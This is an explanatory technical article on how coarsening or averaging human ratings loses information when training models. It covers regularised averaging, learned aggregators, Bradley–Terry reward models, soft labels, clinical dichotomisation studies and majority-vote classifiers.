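# Learning from fine-grained human ratings compared with coarsened or averaged ratings

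## From a person's rating to a training label

Many machine-learning systems learn from people's ratings of things such as chatbot answers, films or proposed policies. The model learns to predict these ratings, or to produce output that people would rate highly. Raters often use an ordered scale with more than two points, such as one from "very poor" to "excellent". An answer on such a scale is a granular rating. Before training, developers often coarsen these ratings, for example by reducing five points to two, "good" and "bad". They also aggregate them by combining several people's ratings of one item into a single label, number or distribution. Both steps discard information. Whether the loss matters depends on how many people rated each item, how much data there is and, above all, what the model has to predict.

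### One item, five raters

Suppose five people rate one chatbot answer for helpfulness, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Ana gives it a 1, Ben a 2, Carla and Dan a 4 each, and Eve a 5. A developer could reduce the five ratings in any of these ways:

| Reduction | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Binary vote (4 and 5 count as good, 1 and 2 as bad) | 3 good, 2 bad | The split, without its strength |
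| Majority label on two points | Good | The winning side |
| Majority label on five points | 4 | The most common rating |
| Mean | 3.2 | The centre, without the spread |
| Full distribution over 1 to 5 | 20%, 20%, 0%, 40%, 20% | Everything except who gave which rating |
| Regularised average (explained below) | 18%, 20%, 6%, 38%, 18% | The distribution, pulled towards what is typical |

Suppose the same people give a second answer ratings of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. The binary vote, majority label and mean are the same as for the first answer: 3 to 2, 4 and 3.2. But nobody gave this answer the lowest or the highest mark. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.96, compared with 2.16 for the first answer. A developer who stored only the vote, the label and the mean can't recover this difference.

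The cumulative distribution is a convenient way to describe ratings on an ordered scale. It gives the share of ratings at or below each point. For the first answer, these shares are 20%, 40%, 40%, 80% and 100%. Coarsening the ratings to "good" and "bad" keeps only one of these shares, the 40% at or below 3.

None of the five people gave a 3, but that is weak evidence that nobody in a large population would. Regularised averaging allows for this by mixing the observed distribution with a fixed prior distribution:

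prediction = γ × prior + (1 − γ) × observed distribution

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. If ratings of earlier chatbot answers were spread 10%, 20%, 30%, 30%, 10% over the five points and γ is 0.2, the predicted share of 3s is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0% = 6%, and the predicted share of 4s is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule using cumulative distributions, which gives identical predictions. With more raters, the observed shares become more reliable, so γ should be smaller.

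### Scale, raters and method

The term "richer feedback" tends to blur three separate choices: how many points the scale has, whether the dataset keeps each rater's answer, and whether the method for combining answers is fixed or learned. Here "granular" refers to the scale and "raw" to the separate answers. Five thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes stored under each rater's name are raw but not granular, while a mean of 3.2 calculated from granular ratings is no longer raw. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on rater disagreement in language tasks, draws a related distinction when it sorts methods by what they predict and how they pool the raters.

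The mean, the majority vote and regularised averaging are fixed rules with at most one number to tune. They treat raters as interchangeable, so if Ana and Eve swapped their ratings, none of the results in the table would change. A learned aggregator is a model that predicts the population's ratings from the full ratings of a few people, after training on items that a larger group has also rated. It can learn the habits of particular raters. If Ana is usually harsh, a 1 from her is only weak evidence that an item is bad, and a 2 might even be evidence that it is good. The aggregator can use this only if it sees her separate ratings on the finer scale, because on a two-point scale her 1 and her 2 are both "bad". Kagrecha and colleagues tested such an aggregator against regularised averaging.

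Model capacity, the range of functions a model can represent, limits how much a learned method can exploit in the ratings. A model that computes only a weighted sum of the five ratings can learn to give Ana's less weight, but it cannot represent the rule "trust Ana's low marks only when Ben's are low too", which a larger neural network can. The more flexible model also needs more data. Five raters can produce 32 patterns of binary votes and 3,125 patterns of five-point ratings, and the model has to see enough of them to distinguish the raters' real habits from chance patterns. Kagrecha and colleagues' argument for learned aggregation assumes both a large dataset and a large enough network.

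### What the model has to predict

The training target is often a single true label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts a majority vote for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. If one rater in five gets the capital wrong, the vote removes the mistake. Plank rejects majority voting for questions like "Is this comment toxic?", on which two careful people may reasonably disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) likewise treats disagreement as signal wherever raters must draw on their own experiences and beliefs.

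The assumption of a single truth also appears in training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model, which has learned from human judgements to score responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual abstraction, in which there is a stable probability that one of any two responses is preferable, and disagreement between raters is noise around that value. On this view, enough labels will average the noise away.

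*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset for training reward models, shows how such a view can enter through data cleaning. At least three people rated each response on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. The team then dropped responses whose remaining ratings still differed by more than two points. In the five-rating example, this procedure would remove Ana's 1 and Ben's 2, leaving 4, 4 and 5 and raising the mean from 3.2 to 4.33. The new mean is better if Ana and Ben misread the answer, but much worse if they represent two-fifths of the users.

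Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement reflects subjectivity. They report that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the final data, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Clearer guidelines may well explain part of the rise, but removing ratings that disagree will raise agreement whether or not those ratings were wrong.

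A developer may instead want the mean opinion, without assuming that anyone's answer is the correct one. For example, the instructions for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) ask people to rate how subjective a text is on a hundred-point scale. They explain that no text has a single correct rating and that averages of the ratings will be used to train a model.

The best single-number prediction depends on how error is measured. For the ratings 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, the mean, 3.2, has the smallest average squared error, while the median, 4, has the smallest average absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated what happens when the target and the error measure do not match. A forecaster who knew the true process and always predicted the correct mean had a slightly higher absolute error (0.97) than a "pessimist" who predicted 0.05 every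 day (0.96), but a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61). A comparison of aggregation methods can mislead in the same way if one method estimates the mean and the error measure favors the median.

For many social questions the whole distribution is the more useful target. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic management, that each win 60% approval on a binary scale. Suppose that on five points the ratings were as follows:

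| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Approve (4 or 5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 35% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 45% | 60% | 3.3 |
| Traffic | 5% | 35% | 0% | 45% | 15% | 60% | 3.3 |

In these invented figures, the means are also equal, so neither approval nor average opinion separates the policies. Yet four in five people hold an extreme view on abortion, compared with one in five on traffic, and a government would want to know that before acting. Variance would reveal the difference here, but as a single summary it does not describe how the opposing sides divide. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) therefore proposes an "Opposition Index" for items that split raters into opposed camps. Across three datasets, items that scored high on this index were harder for models to predict, and the models frequently underestimated them.

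Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. That seems right for the population's distribution but too strong for the handful of ratings per item that a dataset usually holds. If 60% of a population would call an answer good, the share among five random raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points among 100 raters. One of the datasets that Singh and colleagues use has 100 raters per item and another averages 6.7, so the first estimates the population's distribution much more precisely. Regularised averaging and learned aggregators exist because of this gap between the sample and the population.

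The remaining target is each person's own answer. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, that scored predictions of the distribution separately from predictions of individual raters' answers. In one item, four people rated how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean is 1.25, a weakly positive rating that nobody gave, and predicting it for all four people would miss by 3.25 points on average. The distribution puts a quarter of the weight on each of the four answers, which describes the group well but doesn't show who gave which answer.

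For ordered scales, Leonardelli and colleagues score a predicted distribution of ratings by its Wasserstein distance from the real one. On a scale with evenly spaced points, this is the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions. If everyone gives a 5, predicting that everyone will give a 4 is off by 1, and predicting that everyone will give a 1 is off by 4. A measure that ignored the order of the points could score both predictions as equally wrong.

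### Comparing two responses

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores of responses A and B, written r_A and r_B, into the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the logistic formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

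To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when they chose the other. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small.

This set-up loses both the absolute quality of the responses and the strength of each person's preference. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability of preferring the first response as scores of 2 and 1, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of dreadful ones can produce identical data. Wang and colleagues point out that the scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If three people in five choose A, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals 0.6, which means a score difference of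 log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That holds whether the three found A far better or could barely tell the responses apart. A graded preference, for instance on five points from "A much better" to "B much better", records the strength, but AI developers usually reduce it to a binary choice before training.

### Soft labels and calibration

A soft label is a training target that is a probability, not a single class. For the first chatbot answer the majority label is "good", while the soft label is 60% good and 40% bad. Developers can get soft labels by counting votes, as here, or by asking raters to state probabilities, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes. The usual loss is cross-entropy,

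loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

where p_k is the target probability of class k and q_k is the model's prediction. Against the soft label, a model that predicts 60% good has a loss of 0.67, and one that predicts 99% has a loss of 1.85. Against the majority label the order flips: 0.51 for the prediction of 60%, and 0.01 for the prediction of 99%. Training on the majority label thus pushes the model towards certainty about an answer that two people in five disliked.

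If a model never learns who gave which label, training on raw labels leads it towards the same target as training on soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on one label drawn at random from an item's observed distribution has, in expectation, the same loss as training on the soft label. The sampling only adds noise to individual training steps, especially on items where raters disagree.

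Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, also depends on the target. If 60% of people call each of 100 chatbot answers good, a model that gives every answer a 60% chance of being good is perfectly calibrated against individual ratings. The same model looks badly underconfident against majority labels, because all 100 answers are labelled "good", and a model that always predicted 100% would look perfectly calibrated. Plank objects to measuring calibration against the majority for this kind of reason, and Singh and colleagues argue that on a 60–40 split, a model with 60% confidence is more useful than one with false certainty.

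## Statistical theory of coarsened and averaged scales

Regularised averaging discards much of what a fine scale records, even when nobody has coarsened the data. Kagrecha and colleagues build their theoretical case on this point, which follows from the formula itself. To predict the share of a population that would rate an item at or below some point y, the rule computes

Q(y) = γ × Q₀(y) + (1 − γ) × (number of raters at or below y) / K

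where K is the number of raters and Q₀(y) is the share in the prior distribution. Each rating enters this formula only as a yes or a no: it is at or below y, or it isn't. For the first chatbot answer, the predicted share at or below 3 depends on Ana and Ben being under the line and the other three over it. If Ana had given a 3 instead of a 1, or Eve a 4 instead of a 5, the prediction would be the same.

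The rule makes a different cut at each point of the scale, so the predicted distribution as a whole reflects the full ratings. But each share is predicted from only one cut, and the detail this loses matters if Ana's exact score helps to predict how many other people would give the answer a 3 or less.

### The argument for learned aggregation

Kagrecha and colleagues compare regularised averaging with a learned aggregator by way of a third, hypothetical method. This method predicts the share at or below y using only the yes-or-no answers, but it uses them as well as possible. It does at least as well as regularised averaging, which is one of the rules it could adopt. The learned aggregator uses the full ratings, so how it compares with the hypothetical method depends on how much those ratings add to the yes-or-no answers.

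The argument needs two assumptions. One is that the full ratings contain more information about the population's share than the yes-or-no answers do, and that this gap grows as the scale gets finer. On a two-point scale the gap is zero, because the yes-or-no answer is the rating. On a longer scale, many scores fall on the same side of y, so the cut can hide differences such as whether Ana gave a 1 or a 2.

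The argument also assumes that both learners use all the relevant information in their inputs, which is why it requires a large dataset and a large enough network.

Kagrecha and colleagues measure one method's advantage over another by comparing how many raters each needs. If regularised averaging reaches some level of error with K raters and the other method needs at least K′ to do better, the advantage is K/K′. They measure error as the log loss on each cumulative share, averaged over the points of the scale, so they can analyse each share separately. Extra raters reduce the error of both the learned aggregator and the in-between learner. A finer scale widens the gap between them, so the learned aggregator needs fewer raters to match the in-between learner. Since the in-between learner is at least as good as regularised averaging, the learned aggregator's advantage over averaging should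 grow too.

Part of the first assumption is true by logic alone. If a developer makes a coarse scale by merging points of a finer one, anyone with the fine ratings can compute the coarse ones, so the fine ratings cannot contain less information about the population's share. Since the yes-or-no answers for the same y do not change, the gap can't shrink as the scale gets finer, provided that people would have answered the coarse question as the merging implies. Whether the gap grows depends on how people's ratings are distributed. It grows in one simple case and stays at zero in another, though both cases are illustrations and not results from the paper.

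### Normally distributed ratings

Suppose people rate an item on a continuous scale, and their ratings follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a variance of 1. The aim is to estimate p, the share of the population at or below y. One option is to count the raters at or below y. The observed share has a variance of

p(1 − p) / K

The other option is to use the normal shape. Average the K ratings, place a normal curve with variance 1 around that average, and read off the share below y. The sample mean has a variance of 1/K. A small error in the mean shifts the estimated share by that error times φ, the height of the normal curve at y. So the second estimate has a variance of approximately

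φ² / K

The ratio of the two variances is p(1 − p)/φ². At the centre of the distribution, p is 0.5 and φ is 0.399, which makes the ratio π/2, or about 1.57. An estimate that uses the exact ratings therefore needs 36% fewer raters to be equally precise. Further from the centre it saves more:

| Distance of y from the mean | True share at or below y | Variance ratio | Reduction in raters |
|---|---|---|---|
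| 0 | 50% | 1.57 | 36% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 16% | 2.28 | 56% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 2% | 7.63 | 87% |

A panel of 20 raters illustrates the last row. If 2.3% of the population would give a rating that low, 63% of such panels will contain nobody who does, so the observed share will be zero. The other ratings still show roughly where the centre of the distribution is, and the normal shape then determines how much lies in the tail.

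*Estimation of survival functions for events based on a continuous outcome* (2025) applies the same idea in medicine. It estimates the share of patients who have not yet had an event, defined as a measurement crossing a threshold. With a threshold of 29 mmol/L, the direct estimate at the fourth time point was 0.90, with a standard error of 0.038. The estimate from a fitted distribution was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.021 by formula and 0.030 by the bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on resampled data. A direct estimate would need about 60% more patients to reach even the larger standard error of 0.030.

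The saving depends on the ratings having the assumed shape. Suppose an item splits a population evenly between ratings of −1 and +1. The mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1, and half the population is at or below 0.5. The normal formula puts that share at 69%, and adding raters doesn't correct the error. In this example, counting the raters at or below 0.5 has a smaller average squared error once there are at least five raters. A learned aggregator doesn't have to assume a normal shape, but it has to learn the real one from earlier items.

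### A case in which averaging is already optimal

Now suppose that raters are exchangeable, meaning that it makes no difference who gave which rating. Suppose also that the population's shares at the different points of the scale vary from item to item according to a Dirichlet distribution. This is a standard prior for a set of shares that add up to one. It has a centre, the typical share q_j at each point j, and a strength α, which works like a number of earlier ratings already spread according to q. After K ratings, of which n_j fell on point j, the expected share at that point is

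(α q_j + n_j) / (α + K)

This can be rewritten as

γ q_j + (1 − γ) n_j / K, with γ = α / (α + K)

which is regularised averaging. Adding up the points from the bottom of the scale to y gives the formula for Q(y) at the start of this section. With α at 1.25 and five raters, γ is 0.2, the weight used earlier for the chatbot answer. With 20 raters it falls to 0.06.

The expected share is the best prediction here, both for squared error and for the log loss that Kagrecha and colleagues use. The derivation doesn't depend on the number of points on the scale. Once a forecaster knows how many ratings fell at or below y, knowing their exact positions on either side doesn't help. An ideal learner with unlimited data would therefore make exactly the same predictions as regularised averaging. So the second assumption can hold perfectly while the first fails, in which case learned aggregation gains nothing.

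A Dirichlet prior describes most ordered scales poorly because it ignores which points are neighbours. In the chatbot example, the prior puts 10% of ratings at 1 and 30% at 4. If all five raters now give a 5, the predicted share of 1s falls to 2% and that of 4s to 6%. Both fall by the same factor, so the model still predicts three 4s for every 1, although an item that five people rated 5 will surely get a higher ratio of 4s to 1s from everyone else.

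A learned aggregator can therefore beat regularised averaging only if the ratings have some structure that the averaging ignores. This structure may relate the points of the scale to each other. If ratings are normal, for example, high ratings from a few people make other high ratings more likely and very low ones less likely. The structure may also be in how individual raters use the scale. Suppose that ratings of an item have a variance of 1, half of it from stable habits such as harshness and half from noise. If the habits are known, an aggregator can subtract them and needs half as many raters to estimate the item's mean to the same precision. If the ratings are also normal, the two gains multiply, and the aggregator needs 68% fewer raters than a simple count does to estimate a share near 50%.

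Knowing raters' habits can help on a two-point scale too, since an aggregator can learn that a particular rater's "bad" is weak evidence. The theory therefore allows for a gain from binary ratings, but the size of the gain at any granularity has to be measured. In Kagrecha and colleagues' data, the saving was small on a two-point scale and about 44% on a five-point scale.

### The cost of cutting a variable in two

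Statisticians encountered the same loss much earlier, when researchers measured something on a continuous scale and then split it into "high" and "low" before the analysis. For a normal variable cut at its mean, the binary data keep 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the mean, so 100 people with binary data provide as much information as 64 with the original measurements. If the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, the binary data keep only 44%. These figures are the reciprocals of the variance ratios in the table. Regularised averaging therefore loses the same information for each share as dichotomisation would, even though nobody has dichotomised the data.

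The review *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* cites Cohen's demonstration that splitting a normal variable at its mean also weakens its correlations with other variables, and that splitting it further from the mean weakens them more. The correlation is multiplied by the square root of the fraction of information kept, so a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40 after a split at the mean and 0.33 after a split one standard deviation away.

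Dichotomisation is common in medicine. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study by Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials. Two-thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. These trials had larger samples on average than the others, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The three conclude that researchers recruit more people to compensate for binary outcomes, but not enough. The comparison can't show how much of these differences comes from dichotomisation, because some outcomes, such as death, are binary to begin with.

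Mathias, a reader of that post, objected that a test on binary data can detect a difference that a comparison of means cannot. If two groups both have a mean of 0 but standard deviations of 1 and 2, 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below −0.5. Erik replied that whether this is good or bad depends on the context. For ratings, a mean and a share measure different things, so a developer who replaces a binary vote with an average of fine-grained scores estimates the average more precisely but may miss a split that the vote would have revealed.

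A clear example comes from a trial of corticosteroids for head injury. *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials* (Roozenbeek, Lingsma et al., 2011) reanalysed the six-month outcomes of 9,554 of the trial's 10,008 patients, rated on a five-point scale from death to good recovery. The conventional split into "favourable" and "unfavourable" gave an odds ratio of 1.09 for a bad outcome on the drug (p = 0.096, not statistically significant). An ordinal model that kept four levels gave an odds ratio of 1.15 (p = 0.0007). The Wald statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error, rose from 1.66 to 3.41.

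That doubling overstates the gain in precision. The published confidence intervals imply that the standard error fell from about 0.054 to 0.042, which is the improvement expected from about 60% more patients. The rest of the doubling came from a larger estimated effect. The drug's harm was mostly extra deaths, and the conventional cut grouped the dead with survivors who had severe disability. A cut between death and survival gave a Wald statistic of 4.16, higher than the ordinal model's.

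One well-chosen binary question can detect an effect better than a full scale when the effect is concentrated at one point on the scale, but that point is hard to know in advance. The ordinal model assumes that the drug changes the odds by the same factor at every cut, and Roozenbeek and colleagues found that their data violated this assumption. However, in an earlier simulation of a treatment that affected only deaths, the ordinal analysis still had more power than the correct binary cut, to their surprise.

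Other work reports a similar range of gains. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* cites trial studies in which ordinal analysis cut the required sample by up to 40%, close to the theoretical 36% for a central cut. *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* reports gains equivalent to more than doubling the sample in a large stroke trial. A gain that large suggests either that the cut was far from the centre or that, as in the head-injury trial, the effect was stronger elsewhere on the scale than at the cut.

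Armstrong and Sloan calculated in 1989 that binary logistic regression can keep more than 75% of the efficiency of ordinal models in some realistic situations, provided that the cut is close to the best one. In their data, chest X-rays of workers exposed to mineral fibres, the two methods gave similar results. The 75% is compatible with the 64% above because it is measured against an ordinal scale, which has already lost some information. For example, a central two-point cut keeps 79% of the information that a good three-point scale keeps.

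### Diminishing returns from extra points

The figure of 79% comes from a formula that covers any number of points. Divide a normal distribution with variance 1 into groups, and let p_j be the share of people in group j and φ the height of the curve at each boundary. The fraction of the information about the mean that survives is

Σ (φ at the lower boundary − φ at the upper boundary)² / p_j

For a cut at the mean, each group contributes 0.399²/0.5, for a total of 0.64. For three groups with boundaries 0.61 standard deviations either side of the mean, the middle group contributes nothing because the normal curve is equally high at both of that group's boundaries. The outer groups each hold 27% of people and together contribute 0.81. *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984) traces work on such grouping back to Ogawa in 1951 and Cox in 1957.

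In this formula, the information lost equals the average variance within the groups. The variance within a group is roughly proportional to the square of its width, so doubling the number of groups removes up to three-quarters of the remaining loss. Two groups leave a lot of variation in each, so adding a third helps a great deal. With ten, the groups are narrow enough that little loss remains, so adding more helps little.

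*The number of response categories in ordered response models* (Iannario, Monti and Scalera, 2021) calculates the gains from finer scales in ordinal regression. This model assumes that each rating shows which two thresholds a hidden continuous score falls between. Merging points on the scale removes thresholds but doesn't change the effects of other variables on the hidden score, so the precision of the same estimate can be compared across scales. The last column below gives the paper's variance for the estimated effect of one continuous variable, with normal errors and evenly spaced thresholds. The entry for two points is derived from the ratio the paper reports.

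| Points on the scale | Information kept about a normal mean (best cuts) | Variance of the estimated effect (Iannario and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | about 7.2 |
| 3 | 81% | 5.07 |
| 4 | 88% | 3.79 |
| 5 | 92% | 3.18 |
| 7 | 96% | 2.66 |
| 10 | 98% | 2.39 |
| 20 | 99% | 2.20 |

Both columns level off as points are added, but the second starts much worse. Its variance with two points is more than three times its variance with 20, whereas the classical formula predicts a factor of about 1.6. This is probably because the variable in this model moves people a long way along the hidden scale. Someone far from the only cut gives an almost certain answer, which contains little information. Chatbot answers that range from dreadful to excellent pose the same problem, because a single line between "good" and "bad" can't be close to all of them.

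Iannario and colleagues conclude that increasing a rating scale to seven points usually brings considerable gains, while going beyond ten brings marginal ones. In a harder model with 250 observations and logistic errors, the chance of detecting a real effect was 49% with three points, 67% with five, 81% with ten and 84% with 20.

The position of the cuts matters most on short scales. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that, for normal data, larger groups in the centre are more efficient than equal ones, although with three groups the difference is small (81% against 79%). Iannario and colleagues' figures imply that, in one of their settings, a two-point scale was slightly more precise than a three-point scale with evenly spaced thresholds (a summed variance of about 44 against 48). This is consistent with the rule that merging never adds information,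 because merging points on that three-point scale could not produce the two-point scale. Above about six points, the four methods that Iannario and colleagues used to place thresholds gave increasingly similar results.

Which points a developer merges also affects the variance. Merging the two lowest points of a five-point scale, and likewise the two highest, raised the variance by 22%. The same merges raised it by 3% on an eight-point scale whose end points each held only 2% of the ratings.

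In these calculations, every rater reports the interval that contains their hidden score, however fine the scale is. Real raters may not use twenty points so consistently, in which case the useful limit will be lower than the table suggests.

### Data and model capacity

The results so far concern the information in the ratings. A learned aggregator also has to use a limited set of earlier items to learn how to use that information, and Kagrecha and colleagues' second assumption can fail at this step.

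The usual analysis splits a method's average squared error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the systematic error that remains, on average, across possible training sets. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of a particular training set, and noise is the error that no method can remove. Regularised averaging learns almost nothing from earlier items apart from γ and the prior distribution, so its predictions would hardly change with a different training set, but it will always miss structure such as Ana's harshness. A flexible network can represent that structure, but it can also fit coincidences in its training items as if they were structure, and then it may predict less accurately than the simple average.

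A rough calculation shows how much data may be necessary. Take 20 raters, a five-point scale and items on which about half the population is at or below y, and leave the prior aside. The observed share has an average squared error of 0.0125. In the normal case, the best use of five-point ratings would bring it down to about 0.0087, so there is at most 0.0038 to gain. Now suppose the learner is a weighted sum with a separate weight for each point of each rater's scale, which makes 81 weights, and that such a sum could reach the ideal. For a model of this kind, fitting the weights adds an error of about

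(number of weights) × (residual variance) / (number of training items)

If the targets are themselves shares among 19 other people, the residual variance is about 0.022, and the learner needs roughly 500 training items before it beats the observed share. A model with ten times as many weights would need roughly 5,000. On a two-point scale with interchangeable raters, learning offers no gain over the plain average, and a learner with 21 weights would have a higher error than that average at every dataset size, about 9% higher with 500 items.

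Counting weights overstates how many items it takes to train a neural network in practice, because developers restrict what the network can learn, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Even so, the fewer restrictions they impose, the more items it takes to find the real patterns.

The same trade-off applies to extra raters. Kagrecha and colleagues argue that a learner's error falls with every rater added, which is true if the learner uses its inputs optimally. But a learner with limited data must also estimate new weights for each added rater, so its error can rise.

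A developer can reduce the amount of data needed by making stronger assumptions about the raters. If the model gives all raters the same four thresholds and lets them differ only in harshness, there are about 24 numbers to estimate instead of 81, and the same rough calculation gives a break-even point of about 140 items. But if raters also differ in how readily they use the extremes, the smaller model will be biased, and more items will not remove the bias.

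This may explain why statisticians give conflicting advice about fine scales in small samples. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of coronary patients, defends binary thresholds when few patients have the outcome of interest, because continuous models can become unstable and may need assumptions that the data cannot support. But in simulations by Iannario and colleagues with as few as 50 observations, estimates were far more accurate with 11 points than with three, even though 82% of the 11-point samples of 50 had at least one unused point. With 100 observations, 11 points gave about the same error as three points did with 200.

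Their model adds only one threshold for each extra point on the scale, and they simulated their data from that same model. Small samples can bias its estimates when the scale has many points, but in their simulations the drop in variance outweighed this bias. This result is not guaranteed for a model that also needs a new curve or a new set of weights for the finer scale.

To learn the habits of individual raters, an aggregator also needs repeated ratings from the same people. In the rater example above, habits and noise each account for half the variance. If a rater's habit can be described by a single number, such as harshness, one rating on an item whose population mean is known removes half of the uncertainty about it, and ten such ratings remove about 91%. Kagrecha and colleagues assume that every rater rates every item. If a few ratings are missing, they suggest including in the network's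 input which ones are missing. If most are missing, they think the network may also need information about the items and raters, and a larger training dataset.

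## Statistical theory of majority votes and raw labels

The calculations so far concern how well a few raters' answers reveal a population's view of the item they rated. A classifier has to predict labels for unrated items, using features such as the words in a comment or the colours in a photograph. Because it learns from many items, it may make up for a crude label on one item with the labels of similar items. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026, first version 2022) calculate how far this works when the crude label is a majority vote.

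### One classifier, trained in two ways

In their model, each of n items has a list of features, x, and m raters each answer yes or no. The chance that a rater answers yes is

P(yes) = σ(θ · x)

where θ · x is a weighted sum of the features and σ, the link function, turns this score into a probability. The simplest version uses the logistic formula, as the Bradley–Terry model does. All raters share the same weights θ and answer independently. Items with a score of zero lie on the decision boundary, where raters split evenly. For every other item, the correct label is the one that more than half of raters would give in the long run.

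The comparison is between a logistic regression fitted to all the labels and one fitted to the n majority votes. As with soft labels, a tally such as "six of nine said yes" works as well as the separate answers, so the majority vote does worse here because it discards the size of the majority.

Cheng and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Classification error is the difference in direction between the fitted weights and the true ones, since direction alone determines which side of the boundary an item falls on. If the features spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 9 degrees between the two sets of weights means the fitted classifier is wrong on 5% of items. Calibration error is the difference between the weights themselves, including their overall length, which determines how confident the predictions are. Doubling every weight changes no yes-or-no decisions, but turns a prediction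 of 73% into one of 88%.

Suppose that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that each item has m raters. Given enough items, training on all the labels and training on majority votes both find the right direction for the weight vector. The variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m with all the labels, but only in proportion to 1/√m with majority votes. Training on all the labels also finds the right length for the weight vector, while training on majority votes makes it too long by a factor that grows as √m. Adding raters therefore makes the majority-vote model more accurate but also more overconfident.

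For nine raters, these rates suggest that the variance is 1/9 or 1/3 of its value with one rater, and that the majority-vote weights are three times too long. The rates leave out constants, but the full formulas give similar figures. The table below gives the formulas' values for raters who are right 78% of the time overall, and 88% of the time on items one standard deviation from the boundary.

| | One label per item | All nine labels | Majority vote of nine |
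|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction (one label = 1) | 1 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Length of the weights (truth = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Prediction when 60% of raters would say yes | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Prediction when 88% of raters would say yes | 88% | 88% | 99.5% |

The majority-vote model needs 2.7 times as many items to estimate the direction as precisely as the model with all nine labels. Its predictions are roughly calibrated to the outcome of the vote, whereas a user would normally want to know the share of raters who would say yes. If that share is 60%, a vote among nine raters comes out as yes 73% of the time, and the model predicts 75%.

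The slower rate arises because only items near the boundary remain informative after a vote. In the example, a single label has at least a 10% chance of being wrong on 73% of items. With a majority vote, that share falls to 33% of items for nine raters and 11% for 81 raters. On the remaining items the result is nearly certain, and the majority label doesn't show whether the vote was nine to nil or six to three. The share of informative items shrinks as 1/√m. Each of them carries information roughly proportional to m, because the vote combines m people's labels, so the total information grows as m × 1/√m = √m. The information in the full set of labels grows as m.

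### Noisy problems and easy ones

The rate of 1/√m depends on how many items lie near the boundary, which Cheng and colleagues describe with a noise exponent, β. For small ε, the share of items whose expected rater split is within ε of 50–50 is proportional to ε^β. When β is 1, as it is for normally distributed features, halving ε halves this share. When β is 2, halving ε leaves a quarter of it, and when β is 0.5, about 71%. A higher β therefore describes an easier, less noisy problem, with fewer items that split raters almost evenly.

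With all the labels, the variance falls as 1/m whatever the exponent is. With majority votes, it changes in proportion to

m^−(1 − β/2)

For nine raters, leaving out constants, this gives:

| Noise exponent β | Variance with majority votes (one label = 1) | Relative to all nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 |

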